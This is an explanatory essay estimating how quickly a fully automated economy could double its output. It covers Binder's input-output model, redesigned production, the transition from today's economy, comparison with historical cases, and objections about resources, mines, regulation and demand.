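Factories buy steel, power and transport from other industries, which need capital of their own. Suppose that to make $1 of new machines each year, a machine shop needs $1 of machines and 50 cents' worth of steel. A steel mill needs $2 of machines for each $1 of steel it makes in a year, so the shop's steel requires another $1 of machines at the mill. The whole system therefore takes two years to replace its capital, not the one year it would seem to take if we counted only the shop's machines.

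Using value added, which is sales minus purchases from other firms, can allow for this. The shop adds 50 cents of value a year on $1 of capital, and the mill adds $1 on $2, so each has a two-year payback. Davidson and Hadshar were therefore right to use value added instead of sales. But their shortcut works only if suppliers need about as much capital per dollar of value added as manufacturers do, and some suppliers, such as power companies, need far more.

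Binder avoids this problem by calculating the whole system at once. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. He combines the 2017 tables, in 398 sectors, with data on the equipment and buildings each industry owns and how fast they wear out. If *x* is the list of every sector's output, then

*x* = *Ax* + *Wx* + *λBx*

*Ax* is the output that other industries use up, *Wx* replaces worn-out capital, and *λBx* is the new capital that every sector needs to grow at rate *λ*. Households receive no output in this version. Binder then finds the mix of industries that allows the largest *λ*, using a method that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann.

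To automate the economy, he replaces wages with purchases of robots and computing. Each robot works around the clock and does the work of about four people. These are his results before any delays:

| Use of plants | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| As surveyed today | 0.56 | 14.9 |
| Full capacity within existing shifts | 0.72 | 11.6 |
| Round the clock, with normal downtime | 0.79 | 10.5 |
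| Every hour of every week | 1.26 | 6.6 |

Running factories around the clock shortens the doubling time by more than four months. The cost of robots and computing matters much less, since making them free would raise the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.85.

Delays lower the growth rate from 0.79 a year to between 0.63 and 0.68, for a doubling time of 12 to 13 months. The lower figure comes from a simple version with average delays of six months for buildings and just over one month for equipment. The higher one uses separate, AI-shortened delays for each industry. Even if automation didn't shorten delays at all, their effect would be moderate. With two-year construction projects and an average six-month wait for equipment, growth would be 0.54 a year, and the economy would double in about 15 months.

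Most of the inputs are measurements, including purchases between industries, capital stocks, wear and the hours that manufacturing plants run. The costs of robots and AI are assumptions, as is the claim that construction equipment and mines, like factories, could run around the clock. The model has 398 sectors, but Binder had capital figures for only about 70 broad industries, so he gives each sector the average for its group. A chip fab in his model therefore needs no more capital per dollar of sales than electronics manufacturing in general, which probably makes chip production look too easy to expand.

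Binder ran a coarser version for 18 rich countries and found similar rates. This is good evidence that the result isn't specific to American industry, but the other countries' figures depend on the same method.

### Redesigned production

An automated economy would have little reason to keep the production methods of 2017, which companies chose when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap. Binder estimates what would happen if it switched to other methods, considering only those that exist or have existed.

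He is most confident about removing things that industry needs only because people work there, such as offices, payroll systems and drivers' cabs. With AI-shortened delays, this raises growth from 0.68 to 0.88 a year, or a doubling every nine and a half months. The biggest saving comes from offices.

A fast-growing economy should also build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow a billion-fold over the life of a machine built to last 30 years, so most of the machine's working life would be nearly worthless compared with its first few years. Because robot labour would be cheap, plants could also use more of it and less machinery. Together with better management, these changes raise the growth rate to between 1.28 and 1.41, or a doubling time of about six months.

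Older production methods could also speed up growth. In Binder's tables, the growth rate that free labour would allow has more than halved since 1947, because companies have replaced workers with expensive machines. He lets the model use American production methods from any of five years, ranging from 1947 to 2017, for goods similar enough to compare, such as electricity and aluminium. He also includes the other changes, except the shift towards labour, which older methods already provide. Growth then reaches 1.69 to 1.84 a year, a doubling time of less than five months.

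Binder's central range for the growth rate is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. The upper half of that range rests on much weaker evidence than the 0.79 figure. The estimates of how much cheaper each kind of capital could be came from the AI model Claude, not from measurements. The estimates of how far firms would substitute labour for machines come from small changes in wages, whereas Binder's robots and computers cost only about 8% as much as human workers.

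New technology could speed up growth further. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot population, based on how costs in other industries fell as production rose. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, nine doublings would take a little over five years, compared with nine years at a constant rate. But Davidson and Hadshar have no trustworthy figures for robots, and the cost of some other kind of capital might fall more slowly and limit overall growth.

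### The transition from today's economy

These growth rates apply to an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth. Machinery is 1.1% of US output today and would be about 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. He therefore models the transition separately, using 71 broader sectors. An imaginary planner decides what to build while keeping household consumption at or above today's level.

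Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because the economy makes little of them compared with what it would need. Energy output grows more slowly because the sector is already large and needs a lot of capital. Everything else needs energy, so Binder uses energy output as a measure of the economy's size. If plants run around the clock and nearly all extra output goes into growth, the first doubling of energy output takes 2.4 years without delays. With delays and realistic saving, it takes about four to five years.

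If the economy saves half its output and the average delay is six months, energy output doubles in 4.3 years, then doubles again in another 2.3 years. If it saves 30% and the average delay is one year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

Reusing existing buildings and machines saves a few months at most, even if they keep almost all their value. Most of them are houses, shops and other things that people still use or that would make poor factories. Conversion helped wartime aircraft makers so much because the car industry they converted was much larger than their own, but an expansion of the whole economy has no larger economy to convert.

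Binder assumes a planner who always makes the best choice, unlike real investors. The analysis also starts counting time only once mature robots can do all the work. But earlier investment in automation would give the economy a head start that Binder leaves out.

### Comparison with the historical range

The median past case in the starting estimate doubled in 15 to 22 months, depending on which cases the list included, and the middle 80% of cases usually took 5.5 to 29 months. Davidson and Hadshar's doubling time of one year and Binder's of 12 to 13 months are both in the faster half of that range. Binder's redesigned economy, which doubles in four to eight months, is close to the fast end or beyond it. The first doubling of energy output would be slower than almost every case on the list.

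The two approaches measure different things, so similar growth rates do not show that they confirm each other. The historical figures describe single industries that bought from a larger economy and often ran short of customers, while Binder's figures describe an economy that makes everything itself and never lacks demand. These two differences affect the growth rate in opposite directions, so the rates could match by chance.

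The estimates aren't independent either. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting the factory method, and both calculations use BEA data. Davidson and Hadshar also cite past growth rates to support their answer, and Binder takes his shortest construction times from the fastest past projects. He also checks his robot numbers against Denain and Rivière's forecast, which draws on wartime growth.

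The historical range is so wide that a calculation could be wrong by a factor of two and still fall inside it. Agreement with that range therefore does little to help a forecaster choose between eight months and two years. It does count against extreme claims, because if existing plants needed ten years to reproduce their own capital, Binder's data should have shown it.

### Objections and replies

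Some tasks may resist automation. The economists Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which tasks are "weak links", meaning that doing more of one can't easily make up for too little of another. In their model, automation speeds up growth only gradually because output still depends on the tasks that people do. In an early version of their paper, output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would be without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060.

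Binder replies that workers freed from automated tasks could do the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This is a good reply if the workers can switch, but if only one in ten could learn the remaining task, production could only double. Fitting out a chip fab may be a task that few workers can learn, at least for the first few years.

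Binder also examined which tasks physical production needs, using a US database of occupations and weighting each task by the number of people who do it. More than half were unnecessary in an automated economy or could be done remotely. Another 6% involved operating vehicles and other machines, and 8% involved inspecting things or reading instruments. The remaining third needed movement and manual skill. About half of that manual work takes place in factories, where engineers can design the surroundings to suit robots. Another 18% of it belongs to maintenance and repair jobs, which he considers particularly hard to automate because breakdowns happen irregularly and often in awkward places. The weights come from data, but he sorted the tasks into groups by judgement and did not grade every manual task by difficulty.

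Mines are slow to open, and even a fast lithium mine can take most of a decade to reach full capacity. Binder's main reply is about cost. Mining is only about 1% of output, and he calculates that poorer metal ores would lower the growth rate by just 0.02 a year.

This doesn't fully answer the objection that new mines take a long time to open. Suppose the average delay is four years for new mines and six months for everything else. With *r* = 1, the economy doubles in 12.6 months if mines are 1% of capital and in 14.6 months if they are 5%, compared with 11.8 months without them. So slow mines would not stop fast growth once enough of them were under way, but they could delay it badly at the start, when the only mines would be those people had already planned.

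Resources might also run out. The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* argues that producing 30 times today's GDP would take more of the resources now in use than the world has. Binder partly agrees, since he expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. Switching to solar power with four hours of battery storage would cut his estimate of the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.45, a doubling time of about 18 months, and he accepts that four hours of storage would not be enough. But 30-fold growth is almost five doublings, so the objection is more about how long fast growth could last than how fast it could begin.

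Governments could forbid or delay the build-out. Binder answers that it would move to places that allowed it, whose wealth and power would then tempt the others to follow. That is plausible for ordinary factories but less convincing for advanced chips, because only ASML makes EUV machines and a few governments could restrict their sale. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. The person who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. That is fair, because he estimates how fast an automated economy could grow if people let it.

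People would spend some output instead of reinvesting it, which would slow growth. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested half its output would still double every 20 months. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates a doubling time of about 2.2 years, using a standard economic model of saving and including delays and higher mining and energy costs.

The other problem is that people might not want so many goods. A reader of the series asked who would be buying a car every other day. Weak demand slowed the growth of battery, display and vaccine factories more often than any shortage did, which supports this worry. Binder replies that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. This leaves room for just over three doublings. After that, growth would depend on new kinds of goods or on rivalry between states, and demand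 in an arms race has no obvious limit.

Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at most. Binder argues that such forecasts assume full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology rather than economics. One well-known estimate, that AI will add about 1% to GDP over a decade, essentially assumed that AI would stay at its 2023 level. Binder's argument is weaker against Jones and Tonetti, who assume automation continues and still find slow growth. In a later version of their paper, they calculate that 87% of the growth in US private-sector productivity from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950. Better machines add little to productivity until they take over more tasks, so the disagreement is mostly about how soon they will take over the last ones.

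Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains that standard growth models predict accelerating growth once AI replaces all labour, because a larger economy can then produce more workers and ideas as well as more capital. It treats this prediction as strong evidence but not proof, because something other than the supply of labour may also be limiting growth today.
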